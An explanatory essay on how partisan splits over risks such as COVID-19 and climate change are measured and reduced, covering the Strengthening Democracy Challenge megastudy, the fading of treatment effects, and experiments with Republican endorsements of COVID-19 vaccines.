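# Interventions that reduce partisan polarization on risk issues, and what they imply for AI

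## What polarization on a risk is and how a reduction is measured

Political polarization is the division of a public, or of its politicians, into camps with little common ground. In the United States the camps are the supporters of the Democratic and Republican parties, and the gap between them varies a good deal by subject. In March 2020 Pew Research Center, a polling organization, asked Americans how serious various threats were. Democrats and Republicans differed most over climate change and very little over infectious disease, according to Axios' *Parties still divided on climate change, agree on coronavirus* (2020). By early May, they were 39 points apart on a differently worded question about COVID-19.

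Partisan splits over a risk matter because responding to a large danger usually requires wide cooperation. Social distancing works only if most people do it, and a law that one party passes alone may not last once that party loses its majority. Social scientists have tested many ways to prevent or narrow these splits, but their results are hard to compare without first defining what counts as a reduction.

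### Distance, dislike and the party gap

Issue polarization is how far apart supporters of different parties are in what they believe or want on a particular issue. Partisan animosity, which most researchers call affective polarization, is dislike of the other party's supporters. *The evolving study of political polarization* (Erdogan, Jaworsky and colleagues, 2026) describes how affective polarization became central to a field that began by studying ideological disagreement.

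Researchers usually measure animosity with a feeling thermometer, a question on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The score is often the difference between a person's ratings of the two parties, so someone who gives her own party 75 and the other party 25 scores 50. Researchers also ask people to rate opponents on traits such as honesty, or ask how they would feel about a marriage across party lines. According to *Development and Validation of the Affective Polarization Scale*, two-thirds of studies of political polarization never define the term, so a headline about "less polarization" could refer to either disagreement or dislike.

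For issues, the simplest measure is the party gap: the difference in percentage points between two parties' supporters on one question. Percentage points are what is left after subtracting one percentage from another. If 80% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans support a rule, the gap is 20 points. (When Republican support rises from 60% to 65%, it rises by 5 points, even though the number of Republican supporters has grown by about 8%.)

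The partisan gap is a crude measure of polarization because it can differ greatly between related questions. In Pew Research Center's *Most Americans Say Federal Government Has Primary Responsibility for COVID-19 Testing* (2020), 82% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans called the coronavirus a major threat to the health of the population, while 89% and 88% called it a major threat to the economy. A gap can also widen over the years without anyone changing their mind on the issue, because people gradually move to the party that already agrees with them, which political scientists call partisan sorting.

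In the first months of the pandemic, Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about the health threat, but their animosity toward each other fell. Between late March and early May 2020, the share of Democrats who saw a major threat to public health rose from 78% to 82%, while the Republican share fell from 52% to 43%, widening the gap from 26 points to 39. Boxell, Conway and colleagues (2022) tracked animosity over roughly the same weeks through several large surveys in *Affective Polarization Did Not Increase During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. In Good Authority's *The pandemic actually helped bring Americans together briefly*, they report that it fell from just under 50 degrees before March to more than 3 degrees lower by mid-May. Most of that decline reversed after the murder of George Floyd. The gap over the health threat was still 39 points in July, when Pew Research Center (2020) found that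 85% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans saw a major threat.

The decline in animosity is less certain than the widening of the party gap, since two of the five other data sources that Boxell and colleagues checked showed no significant change in animosity. But even if animosity stayed flat rather than falling, the party gap still widened by 13 points.

Disagreement over an issue and animosity between partisans are still related, because disagreement over a new issue can harden into hostility, as *Polarization is the psychological foundation of collective engagement* describes. But Erdogan and colleagues note that treatments that warm partisans' feelings toward each other rarely change their political behavior, so evidence about animosity is weak evidence about agreement on a risk.

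### How a danger becomes a party question

In the usual account, leaders take sides, their supporters follow, and from then on people judge new evidence partly by which side it helps.

Congress divided early over the coronavirus. *Elusive consensus* (Green, Edgerton and colleagues, 2020) examined how its members communicated about the pandemic. According to the account in Scientific American, Democrats sent nearly twice as many tweets about the virus as Republicans did from mid-January to the end of March 2020. Democrats favored the words "health," "testing" and "leave" (as in sick leave), while Republicans favored "together," "China" and "business."

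Politicians may be more polarized than the people who elect them. Kotz, Giese and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians*, asked 714 politicians and 18,281 citizens in eight democracies whether humans are changing the climate. On a 7-point scale, left-leaning and right-leaning citizens differed by 0.56, while left-leaning and right-leaning politicians differed by 1.32. Right-leaning politicians were also less convinced than right-leaning citizens. Data from a single point in time cannot establish whether politicians influenced citizens or the reverse, but these results fit the idea that polarization starts with politicians.

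A party cue is information about the position of a party or its leaders that people use to form an opinion. Following a cue saves people the effort of studying a subject such as virology, which few have time to do, and affirms that they belong to the group. Voters often adjust their preferences to their party's position, though *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State* also notes limits to that loyalty. Cues can also push people away from a position. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, combined nearly 200 opinion polls with an analysis of news coverage and an experiment, and concluded that cues from Democratic leaders had provoked a backlash that made Republicans more skeptical of climate science. On that evidence, even a sincere warning from one party's leader can widen the gap between the parties.

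If disagreement among leaders divides the public, agreement among them should prevent the split, and Canada in the spring of 2020 looks like an example. For *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus*, Merkley, Bridgman and colleagues (2020) read 1,260 tweets about COVID-19 by members of the federal parliament and found none from any party that downplayed the danger. They also surveyed 2,499 citizens in early April. Supporters of the three main parties differed very little in how serious they thought the disease was, and those differences generally vanished once the researchers accounted for ideology and demographics. Ideology still mattered. On a severity scale from 0 to 1, people consistently on the left scored 0.87 and people consistently on the right scored 0.71. The study covers one country early in the pandemic, and the survey captured opinion over only five days.

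Some divides have other causes. In *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, Tesler (2017) found that exposure to news strongly predicted conservatives' doubts about climate change but had no influence on their doubts about evolution. Changing what leaders say would presumably do little to reduce disagreements like the one over evolution.

When people associate a risk with a political party, facts about it become less persuasive. *What polarizes citizens?* describes motivated reasoning, in which people look for information that supports what they already think, find fault with other information, and rate arguments they agree with as stronger. People can also reason with the goal of being accurate. This takes more effort, but circumstances can encourage it, according to *From political to democratic sophistication*.

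Nearby deaths are very concrete evidence of a risk, but in July 2020 Pew Research Center found that 46% of Democrats in counties with fewer than 10 COVID-19 deaths saw the disease as a major threat to their own health, compared with 32% of Republicans in counties with 100 or more. Motivated reasoning is probably only part of the explanation. Black and Hispanic Americans, who are more likely to be Democrats, were much more worried about their health than white Americans, and the disease had hit them harder.

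Trust in the experts who supply the evidence can split in the same way. Cary Funk and Alec Tyson of Pew reported in Scientific American's *Partisan Differences over the Pandemic Response Are Growing* that the party gap in strong confidence in medical scientists grew from 5 points in 2019 to 22 in the spring of 2020. The size of the gap doesn't show which party changed. Democrats' confidence rose from 37% to 53%, while Republicans' barely moved, from 32% to 31%.

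Researchers have tried to interrupt this process in four main ways. The first is to use an own-side messenger, a speaker who shares the audience's party or values, especially one who says something few people expect from that side. The second is value-congruent framing, also called moral reframing, which means arguing for a position in terms of values the audience already holds. The third is misperception correction, which means showing people accurate data about what the other side, or the public as a whole, thinks. The fourth is joint sponsorship, or bipartisan endorsement, in which leading figures of both parties publicly support the same policy, so people can no longer use the cue to decide which side to take.

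### What an experiment can establish

Suppose that Republicans who watched a senator's video about a safety rule support the rule more than Republicans who didn't watch it. The video may have persuaded them, or people who already liked the rule may have chosen to watch it.

Random assignment removes this doubt. The researcher in effect flips a coin to decide whether each participant watches the video (the treatment group) or watches something unrelated or nothing at all (the control group). With enough participants, the two groups will be alike on average in age, income, earlier opinions and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. Any later difference between them, called the treatment effect, comes from the video or from chance. If 65% of the treated Republicans and 60% of the untreated ones support the rule, the effect is 5 percentage points.

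The difference could still be due to chance. With 500 people in each group, chance alone would produce a difference of 5 points or more about one time in ten, and the margin of error is about 6 points. With 5,000 in each group, the margin falls to about 2 points, and a 5-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

A change in the party gap is harder to detect than a change in support because it is the difference between two treatment effects, one for each party, and it carries the uncertainty of both. With 500 people in each of four groups (treated and untreated Democrats, treated and untreated Republicans), the margin of error on the change in the gap is nearly 8 points. Researchers can easily learn that a message persuades people without learning whether it brought the parties closer.

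Separate experiments are also difficult to rank. If one team measures support for a tax among students and another measures worry among retirees, their results don't show which message was better. A megastudy, or intervention tournament, is an experiment that tests many treatments on the same outcomes, with shared controls and one sampled population. Duckworth and Milkman (2022), in *A guide to megastudies*, define it more narrowly, as a massive field experiment with an objectively measured outcome, such as whether people got a flu shot. The term comes from *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*, which reports an experiment on exercise among 61,293 members of a fitness chain. In research on polarization, the outcome is more often an answer to a survey question, which is cheaper to collect but a less direct measure of behavior.

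When a tournament compares many messages, the winner's estimated effect tends to be too high because luck helps determine which message wins. If 20 messages all raise support by 2 points, and the experiment's estimates typically miss by 1 point in either direction, the top-ranked message will appear to raise support by nearly 4 points even though it is no better than the others. Duckworth and Milkman therefore advise adjusting the top estimate downward.

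### When a smaller gap is an improvement

Suppose 80% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans support a safety rule, and the parties are the same size, so 70% of partisans support it overall. Experimenters test three messages. The "even" message raises support by 4 percentage points in both parties. The "targeted" message raises it by 1 point among Democrats and 5 among Republicans. The "souring" message lowers Democratic support by 4 points and does not change Republican support.

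| | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap | Overall support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 70% |
| Even message | 84% | 64% | 20 points | 74% |
| Targeted message | 81% | 65% | 16 points | 73% |
| Souring message | 76% | 60% | 16 points | 68% |

Judged by the gap alone, the even message fails, although it gains more supporters than either of the others. The targeted and souring messages tie, although the targeted message raises support for the rule and the souring message lowers it. The narrower gap also overstates the targeted message's success. It gains only 1 point more among Republicans than the even message does, and most of the narrowing comes from persuading fewer Democrats.

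Which of the two is better depends on the purpose. Someone who needs votes for the rule this year would choose the even message. Someone who mainly fears that the rule will become identified with one party might accept slightly lower support in exchange for the smaller gap. Nobody should want the souring message, but it would look like a success in a study that reported only the gap.

Any attempt to depolarize a risk therefore has to face three questions. Did the gap shrink? Did support rise? And did it last?

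The last of these needs a different kind of evidence, because participants often answer within minutes of reading a message, while it is fresh in their minds. Decay is the shrinking of a treatment effect over time after exposure. To measure it, researchers have to survey the same people, treated and untreated, again days or months later. Suppose they did so a month after the targeted message and found that its effect had shrunk from 5 points to 1 among Republicans but was still 1 point among Democrats. Support would be 81% among Democrats and 61% among Republicans, and the gap would be back at 20 points.

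## The Strengthening Democracy Challenge: 25 treatments compared

By 2021, researchers and activists had many ideas for making Democrats and Republicans less hostile to each other, but no good way to rank them. Social scientists then held an open contest for such ideas, described in Stanford's *Strengthening Democracy Challenge*, and tested 25 of the entries in a single megastudy. *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, 2024) reported the results.

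Nearly all the entrants wanted to reduce partisan animosity, and none of the 25 treatments aimed to change opinions about a particular danger, such as a disease. The megastudy is still relevant to risk issues because it tested whether treatments that reduce dislike of the other party also make people more willing to accept inconvenient facts or to cooperate. If they do, someone who wants to keep a new risk from dividing the parties could start by reducing animosity.

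### How the contest worked

The organizers accepted any treatment that would fit into an online survey and take less than eight minutes. They offered authorship and cash prizes, held workshops for newcomers, and received 252 submissions from 419 people in 17 countries. More than 50 came from people who work on political division in nonprofit and activist groups. A panel of 29 experts helped choose the final 25 treatments, 18 of which had not appeared in earlier research.

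In spring 2022, survey companies recruited 32,059 Democrats and Republicans from volunteer panels. The sample roughly matched each party's supporters in age, gender, race and education. Participants were randomly assigned to treatments, with about 1,000 people in each. A control group of about 5,600 went straight to the questions, and a smaller control group read a text about the three branches of government.

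Everyone then answered questions on eight outcomes, each scored from 0 to 100. A treatment succeeded if it lowered the score.

| Outcome | What a high score means | Control group's average | Treatments that lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | Coldness toward the other party's supporters | 68.1 | 23 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | Wanting one's own party to break democratic rules | 26.5 | 6 |
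| Support for partisan violence | Finding threats or violence against the other side acceptable | 10.8 | 5 |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | Voting for one's own party even if its candidate favors breaking those rules | 52.5 | 6 |
| Opposition to bipartisan cooperation | Not wanting the parties to work together | 20.9 | 6 |
| Social distrust | Believing that most people can't be trusted | 53.5 | 11 |
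| Social distance | Discomfort with friends or neighbors from the other party | 30.7 | 12 |
| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | Doubting true statements that favor the other side | 51.6 | 5 |

The animosity score combined a feeling thermometer with a task in which participants received 50 cents and chose how much of it to give to a stranger from the other party. People in the control group gave 17.6 cents on average, and the treatments raised that by an average of 2.2 cents. The task was a useful check because people can easily report warmer feelings to please a researcher, but giving more cost them money.

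The treatments that improved the thermometer ratings most also tended to increase the gifts most. The correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.83. (A correlation of 1 would mean that they rose and fell in perfect step, and 0 would mean that neither helped to predict the other.)

### What warmed people toward the other party

The treatments lowered animosity by 5.0 points on average, and 23 of the 25 had a statistically significant effect. Academics and practitioners had expected fewer to work. *Megastudy Identifying Successful Interventions to Strengthen Americans’ Democratic Attitudes* (Voelkel, Stagnaro and colleagues, 2022), an earlier draft of the same study, reports their forecasts. On average, the academics gave a treatment a 47% chance of reducing animosity, and the practitioners gave it 56%.

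The most effective treatment, at 10.5 points, was a British video advertisement by the brewer Heineken. In it, pairs of strangers build a bar together and get along well, not knowing that they hold opposing views on climate change, feminism or transgender identity. Then they watch recordings of each other stating those views, and they choose to stay and talk over a beer. The researchers also told participants that if they answered questions about the video correctly, they could choose an article or video to share with someone from the other party.

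Robb Willer, a Stanford sociologist who helped lead the project, discussed the video with Matt Grossmann on the podcast *How to reduce partisan animosity* (Grossmann, 2023). He thought it mattered that the pairs had to face their disagreements after becoming friendly. He also suggested that Americans may have felt less defensive because the people on screen were British and belonged to neither party.

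A text about the news media did almost as well, lowering animosity by 10.2 points. It argued that news companies stir up outrage to attract larger audiences, and presented data showing that people who watch more news have more exaggerated ideas about the other side. It also said that most Democrats and Republicans belong to an "exhausted majority" tired of the conflict. Participants then wrote advice for others on how to resist the media's influence.

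The next most effective treatment, at 9.2 points, appealed to a common national identity. Participants read that democracy had helped make America a leader in technology and culture, and that most supporters of both parties value democracy and reject violence. They then wrote their two favorite things about being American. In the fourth treatment, at 9.0 points, five people from varied backgrounds talked on video about themselves and what others tend to miss about them. This footage came between two short animations about personal stories and democracy.

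Two of these four treatments introduce likable individuals, and the other two describe a group that both parties belong to. Luck probably explains little of their success, since the estimates have a standard error of about 0.7 points and the 25 effects span 11 points. The experiment can't establish that the Heineken video is better than the text about the media, but both were clearly more effective than most of the other treatments.

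Information about policy worked less well. In one treatment, people gave their opinions on eight policies, such as background checks for gun buyers and the legalization of marijuana, and after each answer saw how much the views of Democrats and Republicans overlapped. This lowered animosity by 3.4 points. A chatbot that quizzed people about the parties' positions, including on climate change, and corrected their guesses lowered it by 3.3 points. Willer had expected more from the overlap treatment, because Americans' policy views are less polarized than their feelings, and he thought a different version might still work.

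Explaining why opponents think as they do had little effect. Participants who heard about an opponent's painful experience, such as a supporter of gun control whose friend had been murdered, were 2.1 points less hostile. Those who imagined how their own views would differ if they had grown up in other circumstances were 1.8 points less hostile. A video arguing that the super-rich are the common enemy of ordinary Democrats and Republicans reduced hostility by only 1.2 points, so appealing to a shared identity doesn't always work.

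Two treatments had no detectable effect on animosity. One was an article about how nonviolent protest achieves more than violence. The other told participants that their own party dominated American politics and would continue to. Its designers reasoned that people who felt secure would be less hostile, but the estimated effect was a 0.6-point increase in animosity.

The count of 23 successes makes the weaker treatments look better than they were. The text about the branches of government, which had no conciliatory message, lowered animosity by 1.8 points compared with no treatment. Voelkel and colleagues report in their draft that their results held when they used that text as the baseline. But a treatment that lowered animosity by 2 points compared with no treatment did only 0.2 points better than the text.

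### Why other treatments worked on undemocratic attitudes

The researchers measured support for undemocratic practices by asking participants whether their own party should refuse to accept election defeats, close polling stations in areas that favor the other party, ignore rulings by judges the other party appointed, or prosecute journalists who accuse its politicians without naming their sources. The two treatments that reduced this support most were not among the four that reduced animosity most.

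The treatment that most reduced support for undemocratic practices corrected misperceptions about opponents. Participants guessed how many of their opponents supported eight undemocratic actions, and after each guess they saw the real figure, which was usually much lower. Their own support for such practices fell by 5.8 points. Willer's explanation is that people consider breaking the rules partly because they expect the other side to do it first. Accurate data weakens that reason, and can do so even if people still dislike their opponents.

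The other treatment frightened people by showing unrest and police repression in countries such as Venezuela and Turkey, where democracy had broken down, followed by scenes from the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Participants were then asked what they could do to protect democracy. Support for undemocratic practices fell by 4.7 points.

Messages from politicians also helped a little. In 2020, the Democratic and Republican candidates for governor of Utah appeared together in an advertisement, promising to respect the election result and a peaceful transfer of power. Watching it lowered support for undemocratic practices by 2.2 points and support for partisan violence by 2.0. An article that quoted the participant's own party leader rejecting violence lowered support for violence by 1.6 points.

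The treatment that most reduced support for violence was a video of Democrats and Republicans learning that the other side was less extreme, and dehumanized them less, than they had thought. It lowered support by 2.8 points, or about a quarter, from an already low 10.8 in the control group.

Academics expected treatments that reduced partisan animosity to also reduce support for undemocratic practices and for violence. Their forecasts implied a correlation of 0.46 between a treatment's effect on animosity and its effect on each of the other two outcomes. Voelkel and colleagues found correlations of 0.25 for undemocratic practices and −0.02 for violence. A treatment's effect on animosity was therefore a poor predictor of its effect on support for undemocratic practices and did not predict its effect on support for violence.

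For voting, by contrast, treatments that lowered animosity also tended to lower support for undemocratic candidates, with a correlation of 0.56. This is probably because abandoning their own party's candidate helps the other party win, which is easier for people to accept if they don't hate that party. But only the four treatments with the largest effects on animosity significantly reduced this support by lowering animosity. The correction about democratic rules and the video about collapsing democracies reduced support more, although they lowered animosity less.

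Researchers can only partly explain why some treatments changed undemocratic attitudes. They measured empathy, perceived similarity, anger and several other feelings that might explain the effects. Empathy and similarity helped explain the reductions in animosity, but nothing they measured consistently explained changes in support for undemocratic practices or violence. These attitudes have also been studied for fewer years than animosity. Willer thought they would be harder to change anyway, because the questions ask people to put a principle ahead of their party's interest.

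### Treatments that backfired

Four treatments increased support for undemocratic practices, each by 1.5 to 1.9 points. One was the text about the exhausted majority, which was the second-best treatment for reducing animosity. Another asked people to describe an opponent they liked, a third corrected beliefs about how much suffering opponents would accept to win an election, and the fourth told people that their own party was dominant. If none of the 25 treatments had a real effect, chance would produce fewer than one such result on average, so at least some of these are probably real. The increases came from different political groups in different treatments, and the researchers doubt they have a single cause.

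The video about collapsing democracies raised support for partisan violence by 2.3 points. The increase came mainly from the most conservative Republicans, possibly because the video included footage of the Capitol attack, which many Republicans regard as a legitimate protest. The same video also reduced conservative Republicans' support for undemocratic practices.

The table below compares ten of the treatments on four outcomes, in points. A dash marks an effect too small to distinguish from chance.

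| Treatment | Animosity | Undemocratic practices | Partisan violence | Opposition to bipartisan cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heineken video | −10.5 | – | – | −1.6 |
| Exhausted majority | −10.2 | +1.5 | – | −2.5 |
| Common national identity | −9.2 | −1.6 | – | – |
| Personal stories | −9.0 | −1.3 | – | −2.4 |
| Video correcting beliefs about division | −8.2 | −2.2 | −2.8 | −1.7 |
| Correcting beliefs about democratic rules | −6.1 | −5.8 | −1.6 | – |
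| Threat of democratic collapse | −4.8 | −4.7 | +2.3 | −1.5 |
| Policy overlap | −3.4 | – | – | +1.9 |
| Utah candidates' advertisement | −2.0 | −2.2 | −2.0 | −1.3 |
| Own party is dominant | – | +1.7 | – | +1.7 |

The Heineken video or the text about the exhausted majority would be the best choice for reducing animosity. The video correcting beliefs about division would probably suit someone who wanted to avoid harm on the other outcomes, because it improved all four outcomes, although it was not the best treatment for animosity or support for undemocratic practices.

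### What the results imply for risk issues

None of the eight outcomes measured opinions about how dangerous something is or what the government should do about it. The closest were biased evaluation of politicized facts and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The survey ended with a question about willingness to get COVID-19 booster shots, but the researchers added it as an exploratory measure outside the eight outcomes.

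For the first of these, participants judged the likelihood of four statements that were all true and awkward for their own party. Democrats saw, for example, that unemployment under Donald Trump had reached its lowest level since 1969. Republicans saw that Joe Biden lawfully won the 2020 election, and that more than 90% of climate scientists consider climate change an established fact and think human-made emissions are its most likely cause. So for half the sample, one of the four statements concerned a risk.

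Five treatments made people slightly less biased on this measure. The control group averaged 51.6, and the lowest treatment average was 49.1, among people who had read about their common national identity. This difference doesn't show that they accepted the climate statement more readily, because the same treatment reduced denial of recent presidential election results, another of the four statements.

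Across all 25 treatments, effects on biased evaluation had a correlation of 0.45 with effects on animosity. Differences in how well treatments reduced animosity therefore account for only about a fifth of the differences in how well they reduced biased evaluation (0.45² ≈ 0.20). The Heineken video, for example, lowered animosity more than any other treatment, but the people who watched it averaged 51.7 on biased evaluation, almost exactly the same as the control group.

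The correlation with cooperation was stronger, at 0.60. The researchers asked people whether they wanted the parties' elected representatives to work together, even if it meant compromising on issues they cared about. Six treatments reduced opposition to cooperation, by at most 2.5 points. Most people already liked the idea, so there was little opposition to reduce. Liking cooperation in general is also much easier than accepting a particular compromise on a carbon tax or a vaccine rule.

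Showing people how much the parties' policy views overlap increased their opposition to cooperation by 1.9 points. Announcing that "both parties already agree" about a risk might therefore backfire. The effect is small, and the study made 200 comparisons between treatments and the control group, so the finding needs to be replicated. Still, the result provides no evidence that general evidence of agreement makes people want to cooperate.

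Voelkel and colleagues advise against expecting that correcting a misperception will change unrelated attitudes. Learning that opponents respect elections made people more respectful of elections, but there is no reason to think it would make them worry more about a flood. So a correction about climate opinion, or a policy that both parties sponsor, needs to be tested separately.

Reducing animosity could still matter before a risk becomes a partisan issue. *How Affective Polarization Shapes Americans’ Political Beliefs*, a study of responses to COVID-19, found that animosity had little effect on beliefs about already politicized issues but politicized apparently neutral ones. On that evidence, a campaign against animosity would do the most good early, while people are still forming their opinions. It would not be enough by itself, since the parties' views of the health threat moved apart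 in the spring of 2020 even though animosity was flat or falling.

There is also some doubt about whether warmer feelings lead to fairer treatment. In *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA*, Fetchenhauer, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) ran experiments around the 2024 election with a game in which one player could entrust $2.50 to another. The second player then decided whether the first would receive $3.75 or nothing, and earned the same amount either way. Among second players, 8% left a political ally with nothing, compared with 34% who did so to an opponent.

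In another experiment, Fetchenhauer and colleagues used a treatment that had reduced animosity in earlier research. It made opponents more likable but didn't reduce discrimination against them. This fits poorly with the megastudy, where people who felt warmer also gave away more of their 50 cents. One difference may be that many people in the researchers' "nastiness game" thought punishing an opponent was morally right, and warmer feelings might not change that judgment.

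### How long the effects lasted

About two weeks after the main survey, the megastudy's researchers surveyed 8,644 of the participants again, from the control groups and ten of the most effective treatments. Six of the ten treatments still reduced animosity, including the Heineken video, according to Willer. But on average, the effect on animosity had shrunk to 32% of its original size.

The effect on support for undemocratic practices fell to 7% of its original size, and the effect on support for undemocratic candidates fell to 42%. The effect on support for partisan violence fell to 53%, but the original effects were all below 3 points, so the remaining effect was small. The researchers retested ten effects on undemocratic practices and violence, and only one was still statistically significant.

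In *Why Depolarization is Hard*, Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood (2025) looked for the same pattern in the wider literature with a meta-analysis, pooling the results of 77 treatments from 25 published studies. The average treatment improved feelings toward the other party by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, close to the megastudy's 5.0. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred*, three-quarters of the improvement disappeared within a week, which would leave a little over 1 point, and almost nothing remained after two weeks.

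These effects faded faster than those in the megastudy, perhaps because the megastudy followed up only some of its best treatments, and larger effects were more likely to last. Neither result is encouraging for someone who needs public support to last through a months-long election campaign.

The two teams also compared nearly the same average effect with very different periods. Voelkel and colleagues compared theirs with the rise in animosity from 1978 to 2016, about 0.6 points a year, and concluded that the average treatment reversed some eight years of it. Holliday and colleagues compared theirs with the period between the 2016 and 2020 elections, when animosity rose by 7%, more than the average treatment reduced it. Both comparisons are fair, but the first is easy to misread, because reversing eight years of rising animosity for a few days does not remove the causes of the rise.

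Holliday and colleagues tested whether increasing the dose would make treatments more effective or longer lasting. In an experiment with 3,500 people, they gave some participants several treatments in one sitting. In another, with more than 5,000, they repeated a treatment over time. Neither approach produced substantially larger or more durable reductions in animosity. There is a hint of the same pattern in the megastudy, where the common national identity treatment deliberately combined several techniques but did no better than the Heineken video.

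### Changing minds or changing incentives

Holliday and colleagues conclude that short treatments are useful for studying the psychology of polarization but can't reduce it across a society on their own. They think lasting change probably requires changing how political leaders behave and the incentives behind that behavior. In Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred*, Westwood argues that attempts to change individuals face "a powerful, unending tide" as long as outrage wins votes and viewers.

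The megastudy paper describes its aim as learning which general strategies work, so that schools, journalists, politicians or social media companies could apply them more strongly and more often. The aim was not to find treatments that would produce large and lasting change after one online viewing. On this reading, the Heineken video's success is a reason to show people sympathetic opponents regularly, whether through that advertisement or by other means. The paper also says that durable effects probably require structural or institutional changes.

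The two teams differ on repeated exposure. Voelkel and colleagues consider it promising, but it added little in the booster experiment. The disagreement is hard to settle because a few repeated treatments are a weak substitute for a different information environment. Someone who sees three friendly videos in a month still spends the rest of the month with the usual news and social media. An experiment that changed what people see every day for a year would be a better test, but it would need a large platform's cooperation.

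Willer doubts that the platforms will volunteer, because hostile content keeps users engaged and engagement brings in money. The nonprofit groups that try to bring partisans together are highly motivated but have much less influence. The megastudy's strategy therefore depends on the incentives that Holliday and colleagues want to change.

*Experiments Can't Reduce Partisan Animosity* (Keskintürk, 2025) makes the more basic argument that political attitudes form early and change slowly, so a short treatment probably brings certain thoughts to mind briefly without changing anyone's underlying outlook. The rapid decay of the effects supports this argument. The six treatments that still had an effect after two weeks are harder to explain this way, since the video or text was no longer fresh in people's minds. Even if treatments only bring thoughts to mind, doing so every day could matter a good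 deal.

Both teams recommend conversation as the alternative. Holliday and colleagues consider real dialogue between opponents the most effective tool available, although it is expensive and difficult to provide to millions of people. Willer agrees that meeting in person probably works better than watching a video. One field test added a nine-minute series of videos to dialogue events lasting two and a half to three hours. According to Stanford's *Deep Dialogue Works*, participants who also saw the videos expressed somewhat more positive opinions of people they disagreed with, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers could match before-and-after answers for only 259 of about 750 participants, so they might have missed a modest benefit.

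Some of the same treatments may work on politicians. Willer described an experiment that he and his colleagues ran on a sample of mostly state-level politicians. The politicians knew more about public opinion than ordinary voters did, but they still overestimated how many of their opponents' supporters favored violence and undemocratic practices. After the researchers corrected these misperceptions, the politicians became less supportive of undemocratic practices themselves. The correction changed their beliefs but not their incentives, so the next campaign could easily reverse the effect.

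## Republican endorsements of COVID-19 vaccines

Reducing dislike of the other party does little to change what people believe about a danger. A more direct approach is to have leaders of the more skeptical party endorse a protective measure, which changes the cue their supporters get from the party. Researchers had a good chance to test this with COVID-19 vaccines, which were free and widely available in the United States by mid-2021 but which many Republicans refused. That October, 91% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans were vaccinated, according to *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (Larsen, Ryan and colleagues, 2023).

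Donald Trump, who had left office in January, supported the vaccines. He got his own privately at the White House and recommended vaccination in a Fox News interview in March, but he did little else to publicize his support. Researchers wondered what would happen if more Republicans heard his recommendation.

### Endorsements in a survey

*Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans* (Pink, Chu and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey experiment with 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans. Some participants saw Republican leaders endorse the vaccine, some saw Democratic leaders endorse it, and the rest saw neutral material. Those who saw the Republican endorsement reported vaccination intentions 5.7% higher than the neutral group and 7.0% higher than those who saw the Democratic endorsement.

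Republicans who saw the Democratic endorsement reported about the same intention to get vaccinated as those who saw the neutral material. However, they thought less of the vaccine and were less likely to say they would encourage others to get it.

In *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021) reported a much larger effect among 387 unvaccinated Trump voters. Those who watched a video of Trump endorsing the vaccine were "85% more likely" than the control group to answer yes rather than no when asked if they intended to get fully vaccinated. A video of a public health expert had no significant effect.

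The 85% describes a change in the ratio of yes to no answers, which makes it easy to misread. A reader who had downloaded the data posted the raw percentages under *I agree with Dean Eckles that this study* (2022), the statistician Andrew Gelman's discussion of the experiment. In the control group, 44% answered yes and 35% no. Among those who saw Trump, 50% answered yes and 24% no. So the share who intended to get vaccinated rose by 6 points, and much of the change in the ratio came from people moving from no to unsure.

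Even that estimate is uncertain, because the 95% range for the increase in the ratio ran from 1% to 240%. Gelman agreed with Eckles, a fellow researcher, that the experiment was too small to be useful. Pink and colleagues had nearly four times as many participants, so their smaller estimate is more reliable. But both experiments measured intentions, and saying you plan to get vaccinated takes much less effort than getting vaccinated.

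### An advertisement in a thousand counties

Larsen and colleagues measured vaccinations instead. They edited news clips, mostly from Fox stations, into a 27-second YouTube advertisement. Viewers could skip the ad after five seconds, so it opened with a news anchor saying that Trump was urging all Americans to get the vaccine. Trump then recommended the vaccine to people who didn't want it, adding that "a lot of those people voted for me, frankly."

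The researchers could not see which viewers later got vaccinated, but the federal government publishes vaccination counts for most counties, so they randomized counties instead of people. They began with counties where no more than half of residents were fully vaccinated, and left out those with more than a million residents and all of Texas, which had patchy records. They sorted the remaining 2,168 into 20 groups by population and vaccination rate, then randomly chose about half of each group to receive the advertisement. Dropping counties that reported no vaccination counts left 1,014 treated counties and 1,018 controls.

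The advertisement ran from October 14 to 31, 2021. It cost about $99,000 and was shown 11.6 million times to 6.1 million people. YouTube's software selected viewers who seemed likely to keep watching. The advertisement appeared more often on the Fox News channel than on any other, but that channel accounted for only about 2% of the showings.

Larsen and colleagues then compared the growth in first doses between the two sets of counties. They estimated that the campaign added 103 vaccinations in the average treated county, or about 104,000 in total. Advertising in those counties cost about $96,000, so each extra vaccination cost roughly 93 cents. By comparison, a Swedish experiment paid about $24 to each person who got vaccinated, including those who would have done so anyway, so each extra vaccination cost more than $24.

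This estimate is very uncertain. The 95% range runs from 52 fewer vaccinations per county to 257 more, or from about 52,000 fewer to about 260,000 more in total. The researchers also calculated that the campaign prevented 839 deaths, but that figure is just as uncertain and assumes that everyone who got a first dose completed the course.

The estimate of 104,000 extra vaccinations also seems too high for the number of people reached. It implies one extra vaccination for every 58 people who saw the advertisement, although many viewers were presumably vaccinated already and only about 12% of showings ran to the end. Larsen and colleagues cite a review of 40 field experiments on political campaigning that found an average persuasive effect of zero.

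### The dispute over the estimate

The researchers registered their analysis plan before the campaign. The planned model gave an estimate of only 10 extra vaccinations per county. The estimate rose to 103 after they added a correction for county population that was not in the plan.

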